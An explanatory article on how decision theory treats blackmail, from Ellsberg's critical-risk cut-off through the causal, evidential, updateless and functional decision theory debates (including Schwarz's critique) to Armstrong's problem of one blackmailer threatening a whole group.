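# Blackmail in Decision Theory and the Problem of Communal Blackmail

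## What counts as blackmail in a decision model

In decision theory, blackmail is a threat to harm someone unless she meets a demand, where the harm itself brings the threatener no gain. Decision theory studies how an agent with given aims ought to choose, and blackmail matters there because the best act and the best rule can differ. Someone who has already been threatened will often lose less by paying, but someone known never to pay may not be threatened at all. Decision theorists therefore often advise a known policy of refusal. This advice is harder to defend when one blackmailer threatens a whole group whose members respond separately. A post on the online forum LessWrong described this problem, called communal blackmail, in October 2014.

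In law and in much everyday English, "blackmail" has a narrower meaning than in decision theory. LessWrong's glossary entry *Blackmail / Extortion* uses "blackmail" for threats to reveal information and "extortion" for threatening someone to get something from her. Decision theorists mostly use "blackmail" for both, because their models work the same way whether the threat is to reveal a secret or to break a window.

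### The Countess and the Baron

In the stock example, a Baron holds love letters between himself and a Countess whose publication would embarrass them both. He tells her that he will publish the letters unless she gives him a valuable vase.

Any model of blackmail needs a demand (here the vase), a punishment (publication) and a default, which is what would have happened if the Baron had made no threat. In this case, the letters would have stayed in his drawer and the vase on her shelf. The model also needs a value for each outcome to each side. Suppose the values are these, with the default set at zero.

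| What happens | Countess | Baron |
|---|---|---|
| The Baron makes no threat (the default) | 0 | 0 |
| He threatens, she pays | −10 | +10 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he lets it drop | 0 | 0 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he publishes | −100 | −20 |

The Countess would rather lose the vase than have the letters published. The Baron wants the vase, but if he can't have it, he would rather do nothing than publish them, which is a serious problem for him.

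### Ellsberg's model and the target's cut-off

Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, lectured on this structure in March 1959. The printed version, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), gives the victim two choices, resist or comply, and the threatener two, accept or punish. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, points out that the threatener states his terms first and decides whether to punish only after the victim has answered.

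So the Countess has to choose without knowing what the Baron will do. Let *p* be the probability, in her estimation, that he publishes if she refuses. Paying costs her 10 for certain. Refusing costs her 100 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages out at 100*p*. She loses less by paying when

100*p* > 10, that is, when *p* > 0.10.

Her cut-off is therefore 10%. She pays if she thinks publication is at least that likely and refuses otherwise, though at exactly 10% she has no reason to prefer either. In general, the cut-off is the loss from paying divided by the loss from the punishment. Ellsberg called this the "critical risk". In Casselman's example, the victim loses 20 by complying and 100 if punished, so the victim should give in once the probability of punishment exceeds 20%.

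The calculation needs more than a ranking of the outcomes, because the victim's ranking is the same in any case of extortion: successful resistance is best, compliance comes next, and punishment is worst. To give a cut-off, the figures have to be utilities in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. These numbers reflect a person's preferences among gambles as well as among certainties, so it is legitimate to multiply them by probabilities. Nobody can measure a Countess's horror of scandal that precisely, but the formula is still useful for seeing what pushes her towards resisting or complying.

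The cut-off depends only on her payoffs, while *p* is her opinion of the Baron. He can try to change either. A smaller demand or a harsher punishment lowers the cut-off. If he asked for something worth only 1 to her, a 1% chance of publication would be enough. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) applied the same kind of cut-off to nuclear war, asking how likely an American attack would have to look before the Soviet Union preferred to strike first. A blackmailer wants his victim's cut-off to be low, but Ellsberg wanted the Soviet one to be high, because with a low cut-off even an ambiguous warning could make striking look reasonable.

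The 10% figure also holds only if paying ends the matter. If the Countess thinks there is a 5% chance that the Baron will take the vase and publish anyway, paying costs her 10 plus an expected 5, and the cut-off rises to 15%. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of what makes threats feasible, notes that giving in can cost far more than the sum demanded if it encourages others to try. If the Countess expects paying to bring further demands worth 15, it costs her 25 in total, and she should pay only if she thinks publication is at least 25% likely.

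### Why a costly threat needs commitment

Once the Countess has refused, publishing would leave the Baron 20 worse off than letting the matter drop, and he doesn't get the vase either way. If she knows his payoffs and expects him to do what is best for him at that point, her estimate of *p* is zero and she refuses. He can foresee this, so he has no reason to write to her.

Ellsberg said that a threat has "a certain built-in implausibility", because carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. In one of his examples, a New York robbery in December 1958, a woman passed a bank teller a note saying she had a glass of acid and would throw it at him unless he filled a bag with money. He handed over $3,420. In InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), the economist Tim Harford observes that the teller might well have refused safely, since throwing the acid would have earned her only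 a longer prison sentence. When police arrested her during a later robbery, the glass held tap water.

The cut-off suggests that the teller was not foolish to comply. The money belonged to the bank, so he lost very little by handing it over, while acid in the face would have harmed him badly. This put the cut-off so close to zero that a slight doubt about the woman's sanity was reason enough to comply. Harford says banks responded with locks, alarms and other systems that staff could not override.

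The Countess does own the vase, and her cut-off is 10%, so the Baron has more persuading to do. Ellsberg listed four main techniques for making a threat persuasive. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, for instance by giving the letters to a servant with orders to publish them unless the vase arrives. He can put up a forfeit. If the Baron stakes 30 on not backing down, publishing becomes the better choice because it loses him only 20. He can leave the victim unsure which action would be rational for the threatener. Or he can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, which is how Ellsberg explained Hitler.

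Binding and forfeits are commitments in the strict sense: they fix a later action in a way the other side can know about. The other side has to know, because secret orders to a servant expose the Baron to the harm of publication without changing her estimate of *p*. Even an open commitment is risky, because if somebody has already broken the vase, the servant publishes anyway and both sides suffer. Some threats are hard to commit to. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of harm that the threatener can inflict only long after the conflict is over and can't partly carry out now to prove his resolve.

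The Countess can make commitments as well, and a Baron who foresaw a firm refusal would have nothing to gain by threatening her.

### Telling blackmail from trade

"Refuse blackmail" is useful advice only to someone who can recognise blackmail, which is surprisingly difficult. Suppose the Countess is ill and can either buy medicine for 10 or go without it and suffer a loss of 100. Her payoffs are exactly the same as when she receives the Baron's letter, assuming he has committed himself. Yet almost everyone would tell her to buy the medicine, while many decision theorists would tell her to refuse the Baron.

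*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which blackmail, judged by payoffs alone, is a bargain over the gains from trade. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can wipe out Bob's savings by pressing a button, which would cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 for leaving the button alone. If she presses it, she ends with $9,500 and he ends with nothing. If he pays, she ends with $11,000 and he ends with $9,000. Both are better off than if she had pressed the button, and they have a joint gain of $10,500 to divide.

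Blackmail is usually distinguished from selling by comparing the target's options with the default. A blackmailer leaves his target with two options that are both worse than the default, whereas a seller adds an option and leaves the default available. Once the Baron has committed himself, the Countess loses whether or not she pays. The chemist did not make her ill, so refusing the chemist's offer leaves her no worse off than before.

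But it is odd that the default should affect her choice, since she can no longer reach it by the time she reads the letter. The default is also often unclear. Suppose a passer-by asks for $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of the water. The default might be that he walks on, which makes the request an offer, or it might equally be that he rescues the child for free, as any decent person would, which makes it extortion.

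Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, argued over this difficulty at length with other writers on LessWrong. Richard Kennaway held that the default is a matter of fact, namely the state of things before anyone opened negotiations. Armstrong replied that people rarely agree about it, especially when they have had dealings for years. "Pay your taxes and the police will protect you" and "pay your taxes and the police won't smash up your shop" can describe the same pair of futures, and the first sounds like a service and the second like a racket only because they assume different defaults. Vladimir Nesov gave the example of a landslide already heading for your house when the talks begin, so that the state of things before the talks was a house about to be destroyed. It still needs explaining why the landslide counts as part of the default when an opponent's decision to wreck the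 house does not.

A more promising test replaces the default with what the other side would do if it thought you did not respond to incentives. If the Baron believed this of the Countess, he would not publish the letters, since publishing only hurts him. His demand is therefore a threat. The chemist, believing the same of his customer, would keep the medicine or sell it to somebody else, so he is trading. The test also explains why people disagree about the drowning child. The passer-by who asks for money is extorting it if he would have jumped in anyway, but selling a service if he would have walked past.

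This test gets closer to what matters because its result depends on whether the harm depends on the target's willingness to pay. But it has two weaknesses. First, "an agent that does not respond to incentives" is an incomplete description, and the answer may change with how one completes it. Second, the test favors malicious people. Someone who has made himself enjoy publishing other people's letters would publish them whatever the Countess was like, so his demand passes as an honest offer to refrain.

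Armstrong also looked at definitions based on the threatener's motives. Blackmail might be an act in which the threatener gives something up, which makes sense only as a way of forcing the other party to do something, and which the other party wishes he couldn't do. The case of the letters fits this definition. But suppose the Countess owns the left sandal of a winged pair, and the Baron owns the right one and has no use for it. He rushes to stop his sandal going to charity so that he can sell it to her. He gives something up only to get her money, and she wishes he couldn't. Kennaway thought this was obviously not blackmail but something like cornering a market. If so, the definition is too broad.

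A proposal by Oscar Cunningham had the same problem. He suggested that a commitment is blackmail if it makes the other side wish she had committed earlier, and visibly, to refusing. Armstrong answered that all of his own examples met this definition, including the hard bargains. Hard bargains meet it because a seller who commits to taking nearly all the gains from a sale makes any buyer wish she had committed first.

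Cunningham then gave up looking for a boundary and treated both cases as the division of a surplus. If an object is worth £9 to its owner and £1,000 to a buyer, a sale creates £991 of value, and nothing in the situation determines who should get it. Keeping the letters private is worth 20 to the Baron and 100 to the Countess, so there is 120 to share. If he destroys the letters and asks for nothing, he keeps his 20 and she keeps her 100. This division stands out from the others, which makes it what game theorists call a Schelling point. The Baron tries to move the split to 30 and 90 by demanding the vase, and a Countess who insists on her fair share will refuse.

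On this account, refusing blackmail is a special case of refusing unfair terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of functional decision theory, took a similar view of a seller who demands 99.9% of a civilisation's wealth for the one object that can save it. He treated this as a problem of dividing gains and granted that nobody had a general solution to what counts as fair. The account is attractive, but it doesn't remove the difficulty of defining blackmail, because people who disagree about the default will usually disagree about the fair split as well.

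Armstrong wanted a definition of blackmail because he was after a decision theory that resists blackmail and can still negotiate. If no definition holds, a rule of flat refusal may throw away good bargains, and a rule of accepting any deal that beats the alternative gives in to every blackmailer who can commit himself. Nesov had earlier suspected that "blackmail" is just the name people give to offers they have already concluded they should turn down, in which case a rule against blackmail can't help them decide which offers to refuse. That seems too pessimistic, because the Countess can still ask whether being known to refuse would bring her fewer letters of this kind. The answer may well be yes for the Baron's threat, and it is no for the chemist's medicine. To find it, she has to look at how the other side chooses its targets, since calling an offer blackmail doesn't settle the question.

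### Four decision theories

How much weight the Countess may give to that question depends on her theory of rational choice.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act with the best causal effects from now on. Refusing can't unsend the Baron's letter, so if nobody else is watching, she applies the 10% cut-off and pays if she finds the threat credible. A Baron who follows CDT and cannot bind himself will not publish after a refusal, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* concludes that his targets might ignore him.

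Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome, whether or not the act causes it. Refusal can be good news if it suggests that threateners have predicted it and won't make threats. Once the Countess has read the letter, her refusal can be evidence only about what the Baron does next and about future threats, because she already knows that this threat came.

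Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything, including the threat. She compares "pay if threatened" with "refuse if threatened" across the situations that could have arisen, and credits refusal for those in which the Baron foresaw that she would refuse and made no threat. The same reasoning may stop an updateless agent from making threats, since beforehand it was as likely to become the victim as the threatener.

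Under functional decision theory (FDT), she should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. If the Baron decided to write by working out how she reasons, her choice determines both his prediction and her reply, which gives her a reason to refuse. If he sends the same letter to everyone without considering how they will answer, her refusal alone doesn't affect his decision to write, and the 10% cut-off applies again.

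## One blackmailer and one target

At a decision theory workshop, Eliezer Yudkowsky presented a model in which the Baron and the Countess each reason about the other. Armstrong wrote it up in 2010 as *The Blackmail Equation*. In this model, the Baron wants money rather than a vase, and publication would reduce each of their payoffs by 100. The Baron's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
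|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron keeps quiet | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

As with the vase, the threat works only if the Baron commits himself beforehand. In this model he does so by choosing one of four tactics, each a rule for what he does if she pays and if she refuses.

| Tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | keep quiet | refuse | 0, 0 |
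| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | refuse | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | keep quiet | keep quiet | refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | keep quiet | reveal | pay | 10, −10 |

Paying a blabbermouth would raise her loss from 100 to 110, because he takes the money and reveals the affair anyway. Paying an anti-blackmailer would raise it from 0 to 110, and paying someone who will stay silent regardless would raise it from 0 to 10. Blackmail is the only tactic under which she loses less by paying (10) than by refusing (100). It is also the only tactic that earns the Baron anything, so he adopts it.

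The Baron has to predict a Countess who is trying to predict him. He avoids this circularity by imagining himself with each tactic in turn and assuming each time that she knows which one he has. She then chooses between two numbers, and he only has to compare four results.

On these assumptions, it makes no difference how badly the revelation would hurt the Baron. Armstrong remarked that the Baron could also vow to burn down his own palace, since he never has to carry out the vow if the Countess pays. But this holds only if he is certain that she will pay. If she refuses with probability *f*, his average gain from each threat is 10(1 − *f*) − 100*f*, which is positive only when *f* is below 1/11. He therefore needs to be about 91% sure that she will pay, and more sure than that if he has also vowed to burn down the palace.

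The Baron wins because he can make his action depend on the Countess's, while she treats his tactic as a fixed fact that her reasoning can't alter. Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two people can't hold it over each other, because each would have to treat the other's tactic as settled while the other was still adjusting it. A third party can hold it over the Baron, though. If the Countess's brother, an Archduke, convinces the Baron that he will be shot for blackmailing her, blackmail stops being attractive. One commenter thought that the Archduke didn't need the better vantage, and only had to make one outcome unacceptable to the Baron and ensure that he and the Countess both knew it.

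Another commenter complained that Armstrong had assumed away the hard part, which is convincing anyone that you will do something you would clearly rather not do. This is a fair criticism of the model as an account of ordinary blackmail, but it matters less to how the Countess should respond to a Baron whose threat she already believes.

### The Countess can fix her policy too

In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to any suggestion that the Countess was trapped. He argued that the model shows only that the Baron can blackmail a Countess designed in a particular way, and that she could decide not to pay, no matter what the Baron does.

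Two short programs that Armstrong added to *The Blackmail Equation* show how this works. Each can read the other's source code. The Baron's program runs the Countess's on each of his four tactics and picks the one that gives him the best result. Her program determines his tactic, if necessary by running his program, and then picks the reply that leaves her better off. If her program instead returns "refuse" every time, his four tactics bring him 0, −100, 0 and −100, in the order of the table, so blackmail is one of the two worst. He keeps quiet, and she ends with 0 instead of −10.

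The Baron can use the same trick. If his program always returns "blackmail", the original Countess will pay, because she loses less by paying than by refusing. If he always blackmails and she always refuses, the affair comes out and each loses 100. If both programs are flexible, each may need to run the other before it can answer, and Armstrong warned that his programs could fall into an infinite loop. Yudkowsky thought that a Baron whose calculation never finished was not really the Countess's problem.

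Yudkowsky favoured the rule "respond to offers, not to threats". Armstrong replied that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that reliably did this. That isn't surprising, because it is hard to say what separates a threat from an offer.

### Does it matter who commits first?

Since a stubborn program beats a flexible one, each side wants to be stubborn first. One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* proposed the rule that whoever commits first wins. Once the Baron has publicly bound himself, a vow by the Countess comes too late, because she will expect him to reveal the affair regardless. He would lose by binding himself if she had already publicly done so. On this view, a Countess who receives a real threat can't have made her vow in time.

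Another commenter denied that "first" means anything for agents who can read each other's code. An agent's code already determines what the agent will do in every situation, including those it has never considered. The agent therefore can't add a commitment that wasn't already implicit in its code. It can only discover what it was going to do anyway, or let someone else know.

A commenter writing as FAWS distinguished specific vows from general policies. The Countess can vow never to pay this particular Baron only after she has thought of him, and by then it may be too late. But she may already have a general policy of acting as if she had made whatever vow would have helped her. This policy covers the Baron before she has heard of him, and it doesn't matter when she adopted it. The two commenters eventually found that they mostly agreed about this, though FAWS still thought specific vows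 were worth making for their psychological effect on humans.

Between people, there is a fact about who committed first. The Baron's servant either set off with the letters before her vow reached the Baron or he didn't. When programs read each other, neither commits first, but the conflict remains. Suppose each side can have one of two policies.

| | She pays if threatened | She always refuses |
|---|---|---|
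| He threatens only if he predicts that she will pay | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| He threatens regardless, and carries it out | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

The Baron gets 10 from a Countess who pays, whether he threatens regardless or predicts first, but he loses 100 if he threatens one who always refuses. Threatening regardless therefore helps him only if it turns a refuser into a payer. Refusing saves the Countess 10 if he predicts first, but makes her lose an extra 90 if he doesn't. Each would like to be the one whose policy the other adapts to, and the payoffs don't determine which of them will be.

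One reader of the post expected an arms race in which the Countess vows to publish the affair herself if the Baron writes to her, he vows to write no matter what, and so on until one of them gives in or they make each other miserable. Another reader pointed to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in *Reasons and Persons* favoured being a "threat-ignorer" in a world where nobody can hide their dispositions. That advice is good if the people making threats check dispositions first and leave threat-ignorers alone.

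### A blackmailer who predicts the answer

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a blackmailer of this kind. An artificial agent has grown rich by trading shares. A researcher gets hold of its source code, which lets him predict its choices perfectly, and writes a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, it lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the agent can stop it. The researcher hates risk, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

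They called this counterfactual blackmail, because the outcome depends on what the agent would do if it faced a threat. Once the virus is out, an agent following CDT pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher released the virus because he foresaw this. He would not have released it if he had foreseen a refusal, so an agent that would refuse never faces the choice.

Soares and Fallenstein concluded that an agent does better if it chooses its policy beforehand, as UDT recommends, and keeps to it even after the virus is out. CDT also recommends building agents that refuse to pay, and having an agent bind itself to refusal before the researcher gets its code. It recommends paying only after the virus is out.

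Soares and Fallenstein devised "retro blackmail" to show that an agent able to rewrite itself won't always fix the problem without help. Here the researcher has already copied the agent's original code, and the agent can still rewrite itself before he decides about the virus. Following CDT, the agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect the old copy the researcher is studying. If that copy leads him to expect payment, the virus is coming anyway, and a vow to refuse would only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. So the agent makes no vow, and it might pay as much as $49 million to stop someone from installing one.

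An agent following UDT or FDT reasons that the copy will reach the same conclusion, because both run the same procedure. If the agent decides to bind itself, the researcher will find that the copy would do so too, and he will not deploy his virus. This is another form of the argument about committing first. The researcher obtained the copy before the agent decided, but the copy follows the same reasoning that the agent is still carrying out.

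Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, used a variant with smaller sums, called mechanical blackmail, to work out what happens when the blackmailer makes mistakes. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She can't stop the program once it is running, so it plays the same role as the Baron's servant. She starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay.

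Suppose that she wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time. A target whose policy is to pay will always get the letter and always lose $1,000. A target whose policy is to refuse will get it 0.09% of the time and lose $1,000,000 when she does, which averages out at

0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900.

Refusal is the better policy by $100, so under FDT the target should refuse even when she is holding the letter and knows the blackmailer has misjudged her.

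It doesn't take much to reverse this. If *e* is the error rate, refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, which is less than $1,000 only while *e* is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 and FDT tells the target to pay. (The paper prints the second rate as 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110, so this must be a slip.)

The blackmailer has to be very careful as well. If the target will pay with probability *q*, starting the program brings her $1,000 × *q* − $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*) on average. One refusal costs her as much as a thousand payments bring in, so this average is positive only if *q* is greater than 1,000,000/1,001,000. She must therefore be just over 99.9% sure of payment.

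These thresholds are so extreme because the demand is only a thousandth of the damage. In counterfactual blackmail, the demand is two thirds of the damage, and refusal would remain the better policy unless the researcher wrongly released his virus on more than two refusers in three. So it takes a much more accurate predictor to justify refusing a small demand than a large one. This gives a blackmailer some reason to ask for little. But if carrying out the threat would hurt her just as much as before, the less she asks for, the more confident she must be that the target will give in.

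Despite its name, "XOR blackmail" involves no threat. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe a woman who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then writes to her if exactly one of two things holds (an "exclusive or", or XOR): either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would mean that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But paying can't remove termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, a woman who would refuse loses $10,000 on average, while a woman who would pay loses the same $10,000 plus $990 to the predictor. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. The puzzle is about whether to act on evidence that one's own act provides, and it has no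 bearing on deterrence.

### When the letter has already arrived

Yudkowsky and Soares expected some resistance to the idea that a person who has received a real blackmail letter should refuse to pay. Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed their paper for a journal, objected to this idea in 2018. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he asks you to imagine that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and that a blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. FDT may tell you to refuse, on the grounds that people who refuse rarely get such letters. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. As he puts it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," because you have already received the letter.

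He added two conditions to block the easy replies. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, so even a committed refuser can end up in this position. You are also certain you will never be in a similar position again, so refusing can't help you by discouraging future blackmailers.

Schwarz admitted that this wasn't much of an argument. He finds refusing insane, Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational, and neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. To illustrate the disagreement, suppose 10,000 people would refuse mechanical blackmail and 10,000 would pay, and the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of the refusers. Nine refusers get letters and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total. All 10,000 payers get letters and lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. The refusers do better as a group, yet each of the nine could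 have saved $999,000 by paying.

Schwarz doesn't dispute totals like these. When a commenter argued in 2019 that the situations where refusers lose are either impossible or rarer than those where they gain, he agreed that purely selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average. But he doesn't think average success is the right test. He would rather compare how the theories do across a wide range of decisions, however each one came about. By that test, paying is the better choice whenever a blackmail letter has arrived.

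He also accepted that an engineer building an agent to do well over its whole lifetime has reason to consider which threats it will attract. Defenders of CDT can say the same, since their theory recommends building refusers. So the two sides can agree that it is best to be a refuser, but they disagree about whether it is rational to keep refusing on the one occasion when being a refuser has failed to deter a threat.

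Some defenders of FDT deny that having the letter proves as much as Schwarz thinks. In 2020, a reader quoted the LessWrong user dxu to him. Dxu argued that the thought experiment never specifies whether the "you" with the letter is real or a hypothetical you whom the blackmailer is considering, and that if you find yourself refusing, you are very probably the hypothetical one. Soares and Fallenstein had made a similar point about their share-trading agent, which acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. Schwarz replied to the reader that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

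This reply seems right for ordinary blackmail. A blackmailer who ran a detailed simulation of you might create something that wondered whether to pay, and you might then have reason to be unsure which of the two you were. But a blackmailer who relies on your reputation for stubbornness creates no such thing. The argument from policies also doesn't depend on this uncertainty, because the refusers' total is $1 million lower than the payers' even if all nine of them know that they are real.

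Schwarz also raised a more technical objection. An agent using FDT evaluates refusal by supposing that FDT recommends refusing and working out what would follow. Usually no letter would come, so there would be nothing to refuse. The agent therefore judges an act largely by situations in which they don't perform it. Also, if FDT in fact recommends paying, then "FDT recommends refusing" is a mathematical falsehood, and there is no accepted way to calculate what would be true if a mathematical falsehood were true. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general method for doing this. The lack of a method matters little in mechanical blackmail because the description of the case includes how often refusers get letters, but in real cases somebody would have to find that out.

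### Pride and fair tests

A target can get the benefits of refusal without following FDT. Schwarz pointed out that a man who follows CDT will refuse to pay if he is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than give in. Blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. For the Countess to be this proud, the humiliation of paying would have to be worse for her than losing 90, in addition to the 10 she loses by paying. For the target of mechanical blackmail, it would have to be worse than losing $999,000.

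A commenter, James, objected in 2022 that this abandons the distinction between what an agent wants and how it pursues it, and so leaves no standard for judging decision theories. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to find the correct theory. But Schwarz was asking how to design an agent that would succeed in a world like ours, and a blackmailer who expects a refusal doesn't care whether the agent refuses out of pride or because of its decision theory. A different drawback of pride is that a proud enough agent refuses every blackmailer, even one whose threats don't depend on how the agent will answer, whereas an agent following FDT would pay if such blackmailers were common enough.

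Yudkowsky and Soares claimed only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They granted that nobody had defined fairness precisely. Schwarz thought the claim was true only if "fair" was defined to suit FDT.

Schwarz later illustrated the point with a variation on Newcomb's problem. In the original, a demon offers you an opaque box and a second box containing $1,000. She has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000. People who follow FDT leave it. In the variation, which Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, the demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original problem, so people who follow FDT do worse. He sees no reason to think either demon is more far-fetched.

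Yudkowsky and Soares can call the second demon unfair, since she rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. That objection would be less help to someone who had to live among such demons. To decide whether to become a refuser, they would need to know which blackmailers were around and whether any of them went out of their way to hurt refusers. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* observes that many people in the rationality community around LessWrong take FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists on the whole do not.

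### The blackmailer who doesn't look

Someone who refuses to pay blackmail may still be threatened, either because the blackmailer misjudged her or because he never considered how she would respond. James thought that Schwarz had overlooked the second possibility. He argued that if a blackmailer is fallible because he sometimes threatens people regardless of how they would respond, FDT will tell you to pay when the demand is below an amount that can be calculated. Schwarz replied that a blackmailer could still be so reliable that FDT would tell you to refuse to pay even $1.

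Both of them are right. If ruin costs you $1,000,000 and payers always get the letter, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if fewer than one refuser in a million also gets it. Such a blackmailer is possible, so Schwarz's counterexample works. But no human predicts other people that well, so in any realistic version of the case FDT and Schwarz would both recommend paying.

The same calculation works for any threat. Let *q* be the chance that someone who would pay receives the threat, and let *r* be the chance that someone who would refuse receives it. As before, *p* is the chance that the blackmailer carries out the threat after a refusal. A policy of paying costs *q* × payment on average, and a policy of refusing costs *r* × *p* × punishment. Refusing is better when

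*p* × (*r* / *q*) < payment / punishment.

The right-hand side is Ellsberg's cut-off, which is 10% for the Countess. The new term, *r*/*q*, is the number of threats refusers get for each one payers get. If the Baron always carries out his threats, a policy of refusal is worth having only if it reduces the threats she receives to less than a tenth of what she would get as a payer. If he carries out half of them, a reduction to less than a fifth is enough. If he sends the same letter to everybody, *r*/*q* is 1 and the 10% cut-off is unchanged.

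This gives blackmailers a perverse incentive to predict less accurately and to publicize their error rate. A mechanical blackmailer who wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers gets no deliberate payments from targets who follow FDT, because they refuse and she can usually predict that they will. If she wrongly threatens 0.11% of refusers and her targets know this, they all pay her $1,000.

FAWS had suggested a policy in the comments on *The Blackmail Equation* that would remove this incentive. The Countess pays a blackmailer only if he would have threatened her even if she were certain to refuse, and only if nobody, including himself, deliberately made him that way. A Baron who trains himself to ignore her likely answer therefore gains nothing, because she will refuse him too. She does pay off a naturally reckless Baron, since she treats him as a natural hazard, like bad weather.

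The Countess would find this policy hard to apply to a real Baron. She would have to distinguish natural recklessness from the cultivated kind, and a Baron who had cultivated it would claim to have been born reckless. If she mistakes a naturally reckless Baron for a calculating one, she refuses and loses 100 instead of 10. If she makes the opposite mistake, she pays 10 and teaches him that the training was worthwhile.

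However the Baron became indifferent to his target's answer, that indifference hurts him whenever she refuses. He gains 10 from each target who pays and loses 100 on each who refuses, so if he carries out every threat, he breaks even when one target in eleven refuses. He benefits from threatening people without first checking whether they would refuse only if refusers are rarer than that.

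## A threat aimed at a whole group

The case for being known to refuse blackmail depends on blackmailers losing interest in people who won't give in. In his short October 2014 post *Blackmail, continued*, Armstrong accepted the usual rule of publicly refusing, but argued that this deterrent can fail when a blackmailer threatens a whole group.

Armstrong gives the example of American prosecutors, who he says pile up charges that carry absurdly long sentences so that the accused will settle for a lesser charge and spare everyone the expense of a trial. This works only if the accused believe the threat, so prosecutors must occasionally take someone who rejected the offer to trial and get the absurd sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that she will reject all such offers gives the prosecutor someone to make an example of, so her announcement doesn't protect her.

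Soares and Fallenstein had justified refusal on the grounds that the blackmailer foresees it and so makes no threat. In Armstrong's case, foreseeing refusal doesn't prevent the threat. A prosecutor may know that a defendant will refuse and still threaten her, because her sentence will frighten later defendants.

Armstrong considers a world in which every defendant follows UDT. All of them would reject the offers, so prosecutors would have no reason to make the threats, and the problem would go away. But most people don't follow UDT, so the threats continue and those who resist get the maximum sentence.

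In the other world, everybody is perfectly rational and can read minds. An ordinary defendant already knows what the prosecutor would do to him, and he can see that the woman with the long sentence would have refused no matter what. Her punishment gives him no new reason to plead guilty, so a rational prosecutor gains nothing by it and doesn't threaten her. Since real people are neither perfectly rational nor able to read minds, Armstrong concludes that "even a perfect UDT agent must, it seems, sometimes succumb to blackmail."

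His later post on the subject, *Extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters*, describes one extorter with twenty targets. If one target resists, the extorter burns down her shop, and the other nineteen learn that he is serious. He may even hope that somebody resists, since one attack would then get him full compliance from nineteen people instead of grudging, partial compliance from twenty. If she were his only target, and he knew that she never gave in, he would have no reason to carry out the threat.

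A government that faces many potential hostage-takers is in the reverse position. Giving in to one would encourage the others, so the government has good reason to refuse, even if it loses a great deal by doing so. The hostage-takers have less reason to carry out their threats, because they have no other targets to convince.

Armstrong's argument also works only if each refuser is punished separately, as with defendants, who aren't protected by other people's guilty pleas. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a single threat against something that several agents all value. Each agent is tempted to refuse and hope the others pay, and anyone who pays may waste her money because somebody else refuses.

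### How many refusals a blackmailer can afford

Armstrong gave no figures, but the payoffs from Yudkowsky's model of the Baron and the Countess will do as an illustration. Suppose the Baron now holds embarrassing letters from a large number of people. Each payment is worth 10 to him and costs the target 10. Each publication costs him 100 and costs the target 100. He knows how many of his targets are resisters but not which ones, so he has to threaten everybody or nobody, and he publishes whenever someone refuses. If a share *s* of the targets are resisters and the rest are payers, his average gain per target is

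10(1 − *s*) − 100*s*,

which is positive only while *s* is below 10/(10 + 100), or one in eleven.

When he had only the Countess to threaten, the same fraction was the highest chance of refusal he could accept from her. In a crowd, it applies to the proportion of people who refuse. He can know this proportion quite accurately from experience without being able to predict what any one person will do, which makes a group easier to blackmail than a single stranger.

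With Armstrong's twenty targets, the Baron still makes 190 − 100 = 90 if one refuses, but he ends up with 180 − 200 = −20 if two do. He would want one target to resist only if he expected less than 90 in total from twenty targets who had not seen him make an example of anyone, or under 4.5 from each instead of 10.

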